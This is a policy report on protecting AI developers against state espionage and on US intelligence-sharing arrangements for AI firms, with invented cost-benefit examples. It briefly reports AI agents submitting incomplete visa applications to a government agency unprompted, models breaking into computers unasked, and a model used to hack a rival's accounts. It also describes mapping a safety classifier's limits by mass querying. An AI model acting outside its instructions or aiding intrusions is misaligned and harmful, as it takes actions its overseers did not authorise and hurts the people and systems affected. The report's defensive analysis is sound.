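| Part of the assumption | What public evidence supports | What the developer might write |
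|---|---|---|
| Inside help | One engineer copied files for about a year; prosecutors accused two Twitter employees of helping the same government | Two employees on the same team, one with administrator rights |
| False identities | North Korea has placed thousands of people in remote IT jobs; some applicants to Anthropic have used false identities | One remote worker whose name and history are invented |
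| Access to offices | Someone hid a recorder in an OpenAI conference room | Several recorders, in rooms that the search team visits least |
| Time | A Chinese group stayed hidden in networks for years | Two years inside the office network before any theft |
| Technical skill | Almost nothing from known thefts at AI developers | The fourth of RAND's five grades, as a judgement |
| Priority | Nothing reliable | At least one state ranks the company's weights among its main targets |

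The first four rows rest on evidence that the developer's staff can read, argue about and show to an auditor, so the developer could defend these choices to its board without classified help. The choices also lead to specific measures, such as requiring people from different teams to approve any copying of weights and meeting remote employees in person before giving them access.

The last two rows are close to guesses, and they determine most of the cost. If the developer moved from the fourth grade to the fifth for its training methods, it might have to isolate its buildings and restrict its researchers' travel. It would have to make that decision without knowing of any proven case in which a state's best operators attacked a company like it, and it could conclude very little from the lack of one.

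## Opening a government intelligence channel to AI developers

An AI developer that relies on public evidence has to guess how skilled a foreign state's best spies are and how badly they want the developer's secrets. American intelligence agencies may have evidence on both points. Since July 2025 the US government has proposed or started six arrangements for exchanging information with AI companies, but only one could give a developer a classified assessment of a foreign spy agency.

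Officials use the word "threat" for foreign spies who steal from a developer, for people who use its models to do harm, and for models that break into computers without being asked to. Most of the new arrangements deal with the last two. Information about those helps a developer decide what to release and how to supervise it, but doesn't help it judge how strong an attacker its own defences must withstand.

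| Arrangement | Who would learn from whom | What it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC, proposed July 2025 | Members, from the government and one another | Warnings, indicators and software flaws |
| Classified model benchmarks, June 2, 2026 | Developers, from the National Security Agency (NSA) | An assessment of what the developer's own model can do in a cyberattack |
| Section 4(c) partnerships, June 5, 2026 | Willing developers, from intelligence agencies | Potentially anything, including capability assessments |
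| Gold Eagle clearinghouse, July 2026 | AI developers and essential services, from one another | Software flaws and patches |
| Distillation advisory, September 2026 | Anyone, from the NSA, the FBI and CISA | A warning, indicators and a description of copying methods |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | The government, from developers | Reports of incidents |

### From the AI-ISAC to the distillation advisory

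In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended creating an information sharing and analysis center for AI, the AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security. It would share information about AI security threats across the industries that run critical assets, so developers would be only part of its audience. With so many members, it would probably share warnings, indicators and reports of software flaws but not capability assessments, which the electricity industry's center leaves out for the same reasons. Neither of the president's June 2026 directives on AI mentions the center.

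Trump signed the first of those directives on June 2, after Anthropic had revealed that its Mythos model was extraordinarily good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. According to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*, he had postponed the order in May because he worried it would hold back the industry. The final version cut the time the government has to examine a new model from 90 days to 30 and left participation voluntary.

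Under the White House order, agencies measure a model's cyber abilities with classified tests, and the director of the NSA decides whether the model is strong enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies share these assessments with developers "as appropriate". A developer whose model can find flaws in widely used software should assume that a spy agency with a comparable model, or a stolen copy, can find them too. An assessment would therefore help a developer judge attackers' technical abilities, but not how many insiders a foreign service could recruit or how long it would wait.

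Developers outside the arrangement can't see how it works. Officials reviewed the testing framework on August 4 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and the White House had no plans to publish it (Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). So far the arrangement mainly helps the government learn about models. It also gives spies another place to look for the models, which is presumably why the order requires agencies to protect them against insiders.

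The same order created Gold Eagle, the Treasury Department's clearinghouse. Advanced models can find software flaws faster than people can fix them, and several companies may waste effort on the same flaw. Gold Eagle's job is to divide up the scanning, confirm that the flaws are real and decide which patches are most urgent. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reported that developers of open-source models would take part, though Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, did not name them.

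A list of software flaws doesn't identify likely attackers, since any attacker might exploit them, but developers can use it to repair their own systems. Treasury consults the NSA on the clearinghouse, and the NSA also uses unpatched flaws to spy, so it may not share everything it finds with companies. Treasury's capacity is also unclear. In *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, horizonlaunchpad noted that the department was relatively new to AI and had published little about which office would lead the work or what capacity it had.

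The September advisory on distillation, with its indicators and its account of the accused companies' methods, is closer to what a developer's security team needs. But distillation takes accounts, money and many queries to a model that is open to customers. A company that is good at it may be unable to break into a data centre or recruit an engineer, so the advisory is a poor guide to the capabilities of attackers who would try either.

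### What section 4(c) offers

The most promising arrangement is in section 4(c) of the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), also known as National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed on June 5. It gave the defence secretary, the energy secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" through the NSA's AI Security Center. The partnerships were meant to help secure the country's most advanced AI technologies.

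The memorandum lists six kinds of help, and they would affect a developer's defences in different ways:

- Threat intelligence could be a capability assessment, a warning or a set of indicators. The memorandum doesn't specify which, or how secret it may be.
- Joint "AI red-team exercises" could mean government experts imitating a foreign service's attack on the company. They could also mean tests of whether people can make a model misbehave, which would say little about spies.
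- Help with vetting staff could draw on files about foreign agents that no private investigator can read.
- Joint security research would cover work that companies cannot do alone, such as hardware that keeps model weights encrypted while in use.
- Agencies could advise on the physical and cyber security of data centres.
- Technical support would resemble what defence contractors get. The NSA already offers contractors free services that block connections to known malicious sites and look for weak points in systems exposed to the internet.

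Suppose an informant told the NSA how Norland's pairs of insiders get files out of a company. A red team could recruit two volunteers at an AI developer and have them try the same method. The developer would find out whether its controls worked, and the NSA would not have to explain where the idea came from. The developer could still guess that someone had used the method, so the exercise would carry some risk for the informant.

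However, the partnerships "may" include these kinds of help. An agency could meet the deadline with a research project and a set of data-centre guidelines, without sharing any intelligence. The memorandum also gives companies no right they could enforce in court.

Section 4(e) of the memorandum requires the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten the United States. It lets officials share the findings with allies but does not mention American developers. The memorandum also replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum, which aimed to improve intelligence on foreign spying against American AI companies and to get counterintelligence information to developers in time to use it. Intelligence agencies have other, secret lists of priorities, so the change doesn't show that they have stopped looking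 for such spies. But an agency that mostly studies foreign AI models will have less to tell developers about foreign attempts to spy on them.

### What arrived by the deadline

The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026. The agencies do not appear to have announced any partnership under section 4(c) by early December. The distillation advisory may have resulted from work under that section, because the section names distillation attacks among the dangers and the agencies published the advisory shortly before the deadline. They could also have published it without the memorandum.

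The lack of an announcement doesn't prove that they delivered nothing. The memorandum didn't require them to publish the partnerships, and the NSA had already kept quiet about who was in its testing programme. The memorandum also promised a classified annex by early September, which might contain more detailed instructions. But governments usually disclose that such programmes exist, as they have with the electricity industry's CRISP and the DHS programme that clears private staff. A smaller developer would be mistaken to wait for an invitation, assuming that a channel is running and will reach it.

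Two other tasks in the memorandum had the same deadline and might help developers indirectly. Agencies had to draft baseline security practices for the AI systems they use, for review before publication. If the practices are published, companies could follow them without seeing the intelligence behind them. However, rules for running a model on a government network may not suit a laboratory that trains one. Agencies also had to begin setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government. A researcher in the reserve might see classified material about attacks on AI companies, but could not share it with her employer.

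### The Super Intelligence Force

The day after the deadline, Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reported that the task force's head would be Jay Clayton, a former Wall Street lawyer with no technology industry background who had become Director of National Intelligence in July.

Clayton's other job matters more to developers than his experience because he decides the final appeal when an intelligence agency refuses to write a tear line. If he wanted to release an assessment of foreign spies to developers, he would be in a better position to do so than almost anyone.

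The force's announced work mostly sends information from AI developers to the government. Its leaders adopted a charter on October 15, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. That started a 120-day period for recommendations, which should end around February 12, 2027. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and one of the three vice chairs, will build an early-warning system for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to the government (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The charter also proposes studying whether to require such reports by law, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

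Pressure to open the channel came largely from the behaviour of AI models. In one case, agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, which Clayton cited as a reason to consider mandatory reporting (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026)). He wants talks between companies and officials to be "candid and comprehensive", mainly so that the government knows what is happening.

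Reports about break-ins could still help developers if officials replied with what they learned. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders concluded on their own that a hacker had no links to a foreign government. Under a working system, they would report the break-in, analysts would compare it with classified cases, and OpenAI would at least hear whether its judgement was wrong. Several reports might also show that one intelligence service was trying to break into every laboratory in turn. The force has not announced any commitment by officials to reply.

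After the first meeting, Clayton called both commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities", according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*, though he did not say that a state was behind the recorder at OpenAI. He gave no evidence beyond the public case, so a developer could not use the interview to inform its assumptions about attackers.

On December 3, the force met companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The White House's list of agreements, as CNA reported it, did not include intelligence sharing.

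*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA, which runs most of the government's information sharing with private companies, did not appear in the task force's launch. This may be less damaging than it sounds, since CISA gets its best intelligence from other agencies, which Clayton oversees. But CISA's staff have spent years learning what information companies can use, and the task force will have to learn this itself or draw on their experience.

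The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes it as the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group and says that one of the task force's aims is to stop foreign states from misusing AI. It includes the FBI and will organise investigations and prosecutions, so the most useful information it produces for developers may be court records, which are public but appear years after the crime.

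### Sharing among companies, and a filter built on secrets

Developers also exchange information without the government. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to tell one another about flaws in their safeguards, threats to their systems, and dangerous abilities of their models.

The Forum's small size helps, since a company will admit more to five rivals than to two thousand strangers. For example, a member could describe how an applicant with an invented identity got through two interviews, and the others could look for the same signs. Passing on the applicant's name would be harder, because the suspicion might be wrong and the person could sue. Members can use the Forum to share warnings, indicators and a rough picture of what attackers have done so far, but an assessment of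 a foreign intelligence service's capabilities would have to come from a government.

Anthropic's nuclear classifier uses government secrets in a different way. It is a program that separates harmless conversations about nuclear subjects from those that might help someone build a weapon. Anthropic developed it with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that looks after American nuclear weapons, and announced it in August 2025.

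Many questions about reactors or medical isotopes are innocent, and the knowledge of which ones would help a bomb-maker is largely secret, so Anthropic couldn't have told them apart well by itself. The agency gave the company a list of warning signs, written so that uncleared engineers could read it. Anthropic wrote artificial conversations to test the classifier, and the agency's experts checked whether it had sorted them correctly. The engineers got a working filter without learning why a particular question was considered dangerous.

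Such a filter reveals some information, because someone who sends it thousands of questions can see which ones it blocks and work out roughly where the limit is. Anthropic can reduce the risk by closing the accounts of people who do this, but anyone deciding how much secret knowledge to build into a public product has to expect some leakage.

The method works because the classifier has to answer the same narrow question repeatedly. Some questions about spies also take this form, such as whether Norland controls a particular server or whether an applicant has met Norland's officers. An agency can answer these yes or no from its files, as CRISP's analysts do for electricity companies. But a developer couldn't decide from such answers whether to assume one insider or two, because that decision concerns people the agency hasn't identified.

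### Foreign staff

A classified channel would reach an unusually small share of an AI developer's staff, since normally only US citizens can get security clearances. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Some of them have become citizens, and a security chief can tell researchers to take precautions whatever their citizenship. But a team that can't discuss an assessment with the people who designed the training system will find it harder to judge which parts of it apply.

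The government has also treated foreign staff as a risk in themselves. On June 12, a week after Trump signed the memorandum, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person, including foreign employees in the United States, access to two of its models. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its foreign staff's access. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 after two weeks of negotiation. Just Security notes that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

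The article recommends access plans like those that defence and semiconductor firms already use for controlled technology. The checks on each employee would depend on how much harm she could do. Most would need only a simple check against official lists. Those who query unreleased models or run tests on weapons-related subjects would answer questions about regular travel, business ties and contacts with foreign officials. The few who could move model weights or switch off safeguards would undergo continuous checks like those for a security clearance.

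California law complicates thorough background checks. An employer there that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must explain the inquiry to her, get her written permission and let her request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, whose group works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because no company wants to show a suspected agent what it knows. Just Security suggests that agencies could do the sensitive part of the check under section 4(c), keep the evidence and send the company only a recommendation.

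The government could also screen a developer's employees and recommend action without disclosing the intelligence behind it, but nobody at the company could check the recommendation. Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees, four of whom work for a foreign service, and the government's check catches half of the real agents but also flags 2 percent of innocent people. It would flag two agents and about 40 others, so around 95 percent of those flagged would be innocent. These rates are invented, but when agents are rare, even a fairly accurate check will mostly flag innocent employees. A sensible company would respond to a flag by temporarily limiting the employee's access and monitoring them more closely, and would not dismiss them on that basis alone.

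### Proposals for a fusion center

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, has made the most detailed proposal for a permanent classified channel. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues that the June dispute over Anthropic's models went badly because government and industry had no shared facts and made up the rules as they went along. She wants an AI Threat Fusion Center, where people with security clearances from government and industry would work together using classified computers and communications.

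The government would share intelligence about who is trying to get dangerous abilities and how, and companies would share evidence of suspicious use of their models, with private details removed. Staff could then judge which threats were real, help design classifiers and run classified tests. Hersman gives priority to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cyber attacks are common and already have channels for sharing at least unclassified information, whereas attempts to build biological weapons are rare and have no established channel.

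The center would therefore share capability assessments, which the other arrangements mostly lack, but most would be about people who want to misuse a model. Many of these would still help a developer's security team, since a group that can't get past a model's safeguards may try to steal its weights. An assessment of Norland's spy agency, which wants the weights for its own AI programme, would fall outside the center's focus on misuse. Hersman sees the section 4(c) partnerships as an opening for her center, and its cleared staff and secure rooms could support work on both misuse and weight theft, so the government would do better to give it both jobs from the start.

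Hersman cites several related proposals. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, wants the government to designate a "federal fusion point for AI risk information". That seems cheaper than creating a new center, since an existing office could take on the job. But an office that receives reports would not necessarily send intelligence back. *Prepared not Paralyzed*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends expanding information sharing with the AI industry. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues more directly for giving national security intelligence to the leading developers.

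A center for AI, like the one for the largest banks, would be easier to set up than one for electricity, because only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. Smaller developers would be left out, and a foreign intelligence service that found the largest companies well defended might target the smaller ones instead.

Briefing several AI developers together could create an antitrust problem that briefing one would not. If rivals heard that terrorists were close to using AI to make a pathogen, and all agreed to delay their next models, a court might see that as an agreement among competitors to restrict sales. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 seems unlikely to cover such a delay or a discussion of biological weapons. The government could reduce the risk by having each company decide separately after the briefing. It would probably need Congress to permit joint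 action.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Hersman thinks that trust between the government and AI companies is low, partly because officials seemed arbitrary and punitive in June. She proposes a standing body with clear rules and protections for civil liberties, so that people on both sides know one another before the next crisis. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic will test whether such rules can keep intelligence sharing separate from other disagreements.

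Anthropic insisted that its government contracts limit how agencies could use its models. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by moving to remove the company from all military work, according to Business Standard. Other parts of the government kept working with it, including the NSA, which is part of Hegseth's department.

The June 5 memorandum made the consequences of such a dispute more serious. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can switch off or restrict an AI system the military depends on. Section 3(b) directs them to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. It doesn't name Anthropic. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year at a time, and "threat intelligence sharing" is one of the permitted reasons.

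On a plain reading, Anthropic could still join a partnership under section 4(c), which is open to willing companies and does not require a contract. But the need for an exception suggests that some sharing of threat intelligence depends on contracts. A company that loses its contracts could also lose its facility clearance. A one-year exception would be enough for receiving warnings, but a poor basis for designing a data centre around a classified assessment, because the company might not be able to ask later whether the assessment had changed.

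The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum says that eight leading AI companies agreed in May to put their models on the Pentagon's classified networks. That work will require cleared staff, whom officials could also brief about spies without waiting months for clearances.

There is a good case for deciding a company's access to threat intelligence separately from its contract terms with the Pentagon. If a foreign service stole Anthropic's weights, its gain and the loss to the United States would be the same whether or not the Pentagon was a customer. If officials use access to intelligence as a reward, the company with the strictest terms may know the least about its attackers. Companies may also hesitate to report breaches to a system that a Pentagon official is building if they think a report could be used against them in a contract dispute.

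Individual employees of a company in Anthropic's position could still seek security clearances through the DHS programme, which doesn't depend on contracts but normally grants nothing higher than Secret.

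## Deciding whether an AI developer needs classified intelligence

Developers are choosing suppliers, designing data centres and deciding which researchers may see which files before they know what the section 4(c) partnerships will offer. A classified assessment of a foreign spy agency is worth having only if it would change some of those decisions.

Some people think developers can't make these choices well without the intelligence. Others think a developer can manage without it by assuming it faces the strongest existing attacker. One could also argue that the government should read the intelligence and give developers only a specification to meet. The strength of each argument depends on which aspect of the attacker is in question.

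### What a developer has to assume

A developer that writes "a capable state" in its attacker assumption has settled very little. The table breaks that attacker into six parameters.

| Parameter | What public evidence can bound | What only intelligence could show | Design choice that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and staff | Leading states have cyber budgets in the billions, so money need not limit an operation they care about | How many people an agency has assigned to AI companies | How many separate barriers to build, and how many analysts to keep on watch |
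| Unknown software flaws | Chinese hackers have broken into Microsoft, the State Department and US telecommunications companies | Which products the agency can break into now, and whether it would use up a flaw on this target | Whether the machines that hold model weights connect to any other network |
| Insiders | Two insiders at one company, as prosecutors alleged at Twitter | Whether the agency has already recruited someone at the company | How many people must approve a copy, and how finely to divide knowledge among staff |
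| Physical and supply-chain access | Someone hid a recorder at OpenAI; data centres are easy to find | Whether the agency has tampered with a particular supplier's equipment | Which suppliers to use, and which parts to inspect |
| Patience | Hackers have stayed in networks for years | How long the agency's managers will pay for an operation that has produced nothing | How long to keep logs, and how often to rebuild machines from scratch |
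| Priority | Chinese companies copy American models by distillation | Whether a government has ordered its spies to get this developer's secrets | Whether to build the most expensive defences at all, and which asset to protect first |

Intelligence would change the design much less for some parameters than for others. One example is unknown software flaws, which have no patch because the software's maker hasn't discovered them. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, in *The Cipher Brief*, lists the three Chinese break-ins above, and an agency that got into Microsoft can probably get into a company that runs Microsoft's products. Less skilled attackers are catching up too. According to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, in *The Indian Express*, the security firm Hacktron AI said that three of its researchers used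 an Anthropic model in July 2026 to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. From there they reached some of OpenAI's internal systems, including its main store of code.

A developer should therefore assume that any single product it relies on may fail. Knowing which product an agency can break into this month wouldn't affect the sensible design, and the answer would change over time. The developer also doesn't need to know how patient an attacker is, because keeping logs for three years costs little more than keeping them for one.

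It is harder to judge whether a developer needs classified intelligence about insiders. Public cases are enough to justify planning for two dishonest employees. Vetting applicants won't catch everyone, because state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join, as Constantin notes Anthropic has warned investors. But a developer would want better evidence before planning for four or five insiders, because it would have to divide its research so finely that colleagues could no longer discuss it freely.

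Classified intelligence would help an AI developer most in judging its supply chain and how high a priority it is for foreign intelligence agencies. No developer can inspect every part from every supplier, so a warning about one maker's network equipment, which nobody could guess from public sources, would save a great deal of work. A developer's priority largely determines how much money, staff and time an agency will spend on targeting it, and the public evidence on this is mixed. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports the official view that Chinese companies are systematically distilling American models, which is good evidence that they want what American developers have. But a company that can get much of it by querying the models has less reason to want its government to steal the rest.

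### The case for access

Those who think access is necessary can start from these two parameters. A developer can't easily move a data centre after building it, and Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, points out that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build. A developer that underestimates attackers when planning a data centre may be unable to correct the mistake before someone exploits it.

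*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) predicts that hostile states will have more reason to attack data centres, which are easy to identify, as AI becomes a source of national power. Companies may therefore need to partner with governments to understand the threats against them.

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar view from interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cyber security. One industry interviewee complained that the government shares too much technical data that companies can get themselves, and too few assessments that could guide executives. The report recommends telling developers whether states are targeting their models, and how seriously, so that they can decide how much to spend on security. It also suggests that officials help developers estimate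 how likely each method of attack is.

This is a good case for giving developers assessments, but it doesn't show that they need them before they can defend themselves. Several of OpenAI's known weaknesses had nothing to do with a lack of threat intelligence. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Three said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools. Some employees had been raising concerns since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls and now reviews its tools regularly.

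An executive who has heard these warnings and not acted on them already knows about the threat from spies. A classified briefing might still have persuaded OpenAI's leaders to act sooner, since an official describing a real operation is harder to ignore than a worried engineer. But a company that needs a briefing before it will fix known faults has a management problem.

The intelligence may also not exist. Mitch and colleagues recommended that the government review the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which guides what American agencies collect, to make sure it ranks threats to AI developers properly. If agencies have spent little effort on the subject, a briefer may report having seen nothing, and the audience may wrongly conclude that nothing is happening.

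Access also has drawbacks for the developer. Cleared employees can't share what they learn with most of their colleagues, many of whom are foreign nationals. Mitch and colleagues warn that a security team can receive more information than it can process, and may then miss the reports that would help it stop an attack.

### When a briefing would change the decision

An invented example shows when a briefing is worth these costs. A developer is considering a stronger defence that would cost $200 million a year. A theft of its model weights would cost it $10 billion. At present, a state that tried to steal them would be certain to succeed. The stronger defence would halve that chance, to 50 percent. The developer can work out how much the defence saves in an average year:

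yearly saving = yearly chance that a state tries × 50% × $10 billion

The expected annual saving from the defence is $5 billion multiplied by the chance of an attempt that year. The defence pays for itself if the saving is more than $200 million, so that chance must be above 4 percent.

The 4 percent figure holds only if an attempt would otherwise be certain to succeed. If a state would succeed only 60 percent of the time against the present defences, halving that chance would lower it by 30 percentage points instead of 50. The defence would then be worth its cost only if the chance of an attempt were above about 6.7 percent.

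Suppose the developer asks three outside experts how likely an attempt is, and they say 8, 15 and 30 percent. All three are above 4 percent, so the developer should buy the defence whichever expert is right. It might learn from a briefing that the true figure is nearer 25 percent than 15, but it would still spend the $200 million. The briefing would also be unnecessary if all three estimates were below 4 percent.

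If the experts say 1, 3 and 12 percent instead, the right decision depends on which of them is correct, and a briefing could settle it. In a simpler case, the chance is either 2 percent or 10 percent, and both are equally likely. The average is 6 percent, so a developer without a briefing should buy the defence. But if the true figure is 2 percent, it will spend $200 million a year to save $100 million. A reliable briefing would prevent that $100 million loss in one case out of two, so it is worth $50 million a year on average. If the two possible figures were 8 and 20 percent, the briefing would be worth nothing for this decision, because the developer should buy the defence either way.

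The price of the defence matters as much as the range of estimates. The next table uses the same $10 billion loss and treats each measure as if the developer bought it alone. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Cut in the chance that an attempt succeeds | Pays if the yearly chance of an attempt is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people must approve any copying of weights | $2 million | 10 percentage points | 0.2% |
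| The stronger defence | $200 million | 50 percentage points | 4% |
| Isolated sites, with limits on staff travel | $1 billion | 60 percentage points | About 17% |

Few people who follow the subject would put the chance of an attempt on a leading developer below 0.2 percent a year, so the developer can adopt the approval rule without asking anyone. But for the isolated sites, careful people could disagree about whether the chance is above or below 17 percent. Intelligence is therefore most useful for the most expensive decisions.

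The example includes only the developer's own losses. Suppose that a theft would also do $40 billion of harm to other people, because the thieves used the model for cyber attacks or shared it with someone who wanted a weapon. The loss to the country would then be $50 billion, and the defence would be worth buying if the chance of an attempt were above 0.8 percent. A developer that put the chance at 2 percent would refuse the defence, even though the public would be better off if the developer bought it. A briefing that confirmed the 2 percent would make the developer more confident in refusing.

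Mitch and colleagues make the same point without numbers. The public would bear most of the harm from a theft or misuse, so the developer's commercial incentives are too weak to produce enough security. Better information doesn't solve this problem, because it helps a company pursue its own interests more accurately.

The example also treats the loss as a fixed sum. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, concludes that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently. Security against theft probably works similarly. A state that fails to steal a model may train a comparable one two years later, so the $10 billion should be the value of that two-year delay. The $200 million also leaves out the research lost when the developer's staff work more slowly, which could easily cost more than the guards and equipment.

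### Assuming the strongest attacker

A developer could avoid the problem of getting access to classified intelligence by assuming it faces the best-resourced state operations, the top grade on RAND's scale, and designing its security to match. Every employee could read and criticise that assumption, including foreign researchers who can't get a clearance. The company would not have to wait for an agency to share intelligence or worry about leaking it.

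The assumption would also stay accurate for longer than an assessment. A government can decide in a month that it wants a company's weights, but the company may need years to build a secure site. A developer that learned from a briefing in 2026 that no state was interested in its weights would be unwise to plan a data centre for 2030 on that basis. This is the best reason to prefer a pessimistic assumption to current intelligence, and a briefing can't remove the problem, because no agency can be sure what a foreign government will want in four years.

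According to an older estimate in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary of a talk, most developers were at the second or third of RAND's five security levels. Reaching the fifth could take five years of research and a massive investment, and a company that did this alone would fall behind its competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense.

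A company can easily write that it defends against the strongest attacker, so it may well do that and then build a weaker defence. Its employees and investors would then have a document describing a defence that doesn't exist. The company would be better off naming a weaker attacker that it can stop and admitting that it accepts the risk from stronger ones.

Assuming the strongest attacker also doesn't help a developer divide a limited budget. That attacker can use every method, so the developer has no reason to deal with one before another. It may spend most of the money on the easiest threat to picture, such as theft of the weights, and leave easier routes open. In October 2026 the start-up Cathedral Systems said that it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said that the data included some business contacts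 and basic account records. Securing the weights would not have prevented this, and it would not stop customers from copying a model by distillation.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that 70 percent of state attempts target research methods and conversations, that these thefts would cost as much as a theft of weights, and that the stronger defence protects only the weights. The defence then halves the success rate of only 30 percent of attempts, which lowers the overall chance of success by 15 percentage points instead of 50. It pays only if the chance of an attempt is above about 13 percent. The experts who estimated 15 and 30 percent would still favour the defence, but the one who estimated 8 percent no longer would.

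An AI developer defending against a state needs to know whether the state will attack and which route it would prefer. Without intelligence, the developer can reduce the problem by first buying cheap measures that help against every route, such as limits on who can read research documents. Assuming the strongest attacker works well for choosing these measures. But before building a billion-dollar campus, the developer needs some reason to think the attacker would use a route that the campus protects against.

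### Letting the government write the specification

The government could treat AI developers as it treats nuclear plants, whose regulator reads the intelligence and tells operators only what kind of attacker they must defend against. This would keep the most sensitive reports inside the government. The regulator could also account for harm to the public that a developer leaves out of its own calculations. Since every large developer would have to meet the same specification, none would lose ground to an American competitor by meeting it.

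The arrangement depends on an authority that can write the specification and make companies follow it. Mitch and colleagues studied security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity and health care and designed three systems that could apply to AI developers. They also described a fourth option, in which companies regulate themselves with government help.

| Model | Who would set the requirements | What would happen to a developer that failed them | How strong the protection would be |
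|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | An institute in the Commerce Department, under a new law | Deadlines for repairs, then fines, a halt to training or public naming | Roughly RAND's third and fourth levels for the most powerful models |
| Authorisation for federal use | The White House budget office and the office that approves cloud services for agencies | It could lose its permission to supply federal agencies | Up to the fifth level for models that handle Secret and Top Secret data |
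| Industry certification | A committee of developers and security experts | It could lose its certificate, and the consortium could publish the failure | Probably weaker, so that companies would join |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each developer | Nothing | Whatever each developer chose |

Only the government-enforced standards would bind a developer that didn't want to take part. Mitch and colleagues rate them highest for security and likely compliance by companies, but also as the heaviest burden on the industry. They doubt that an industry body could enforce much by itself. They say the bodies that set security rules for the electricity grid and payment cards rely on powers that come from the government, and no one has given an AI consortium such powers.

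Even the strictest model falls short of a design basis threat. One of its sample requirements is that a developer prevent "sophisticated nation-state actors" from accessing model weights. Like the public part of the nuclear rule, this requirement gives no numbers, so someone would still have to decide how many insiders a "sophisticated" state has and how long it will wait. The model is also generally set at the third and fourth of RAND's levels, so it wouldn't require most developers to stop a top-priority operation by one of the best agencies.

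The report would give this work to a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models with companies' agreement. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and considers that too little even to assess models reliably. CAISI is not an intelligence agency, but neither is the nuclear regulator. One workable division would have the NSA estimate what attackers can do and the Commerce Department decide which attackers a developer must stop.

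Keeping those jobs apart would also guard against a mistake made in the nuclear industry, where GAO found that consulting nuclear companies during the threat assessment gave them an opportunity to influence it. Mitch and colleagues recommend involving companies closely, because firms that help write rules are more likely to accept them and because officials may lack the expertise to keep up with AI. The government can follow both lessons by consulting developers about defences but leaving them out of the threat assessment.

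Enforcement would be harder than for a nuclear plant, because a regulator can take away a plant's operating licence, but an AI developer doesn't need a licence to train a model. Mitch and colleagues suggest fines for the worst violations that start at $10 million and might grow by $5 million a day, up to perhaps 2 percent of yearly revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that limit would be $400 million, twice the yearly cost of the stronger defence in the invented example. A fine of that size could make building the defence cheaper than going without it, provided that inspectors discovered it was missing. But in the industries Mitch and colleagues studied, regulators mostly used penalties to prompt repairs and seldom imposed severe ones.

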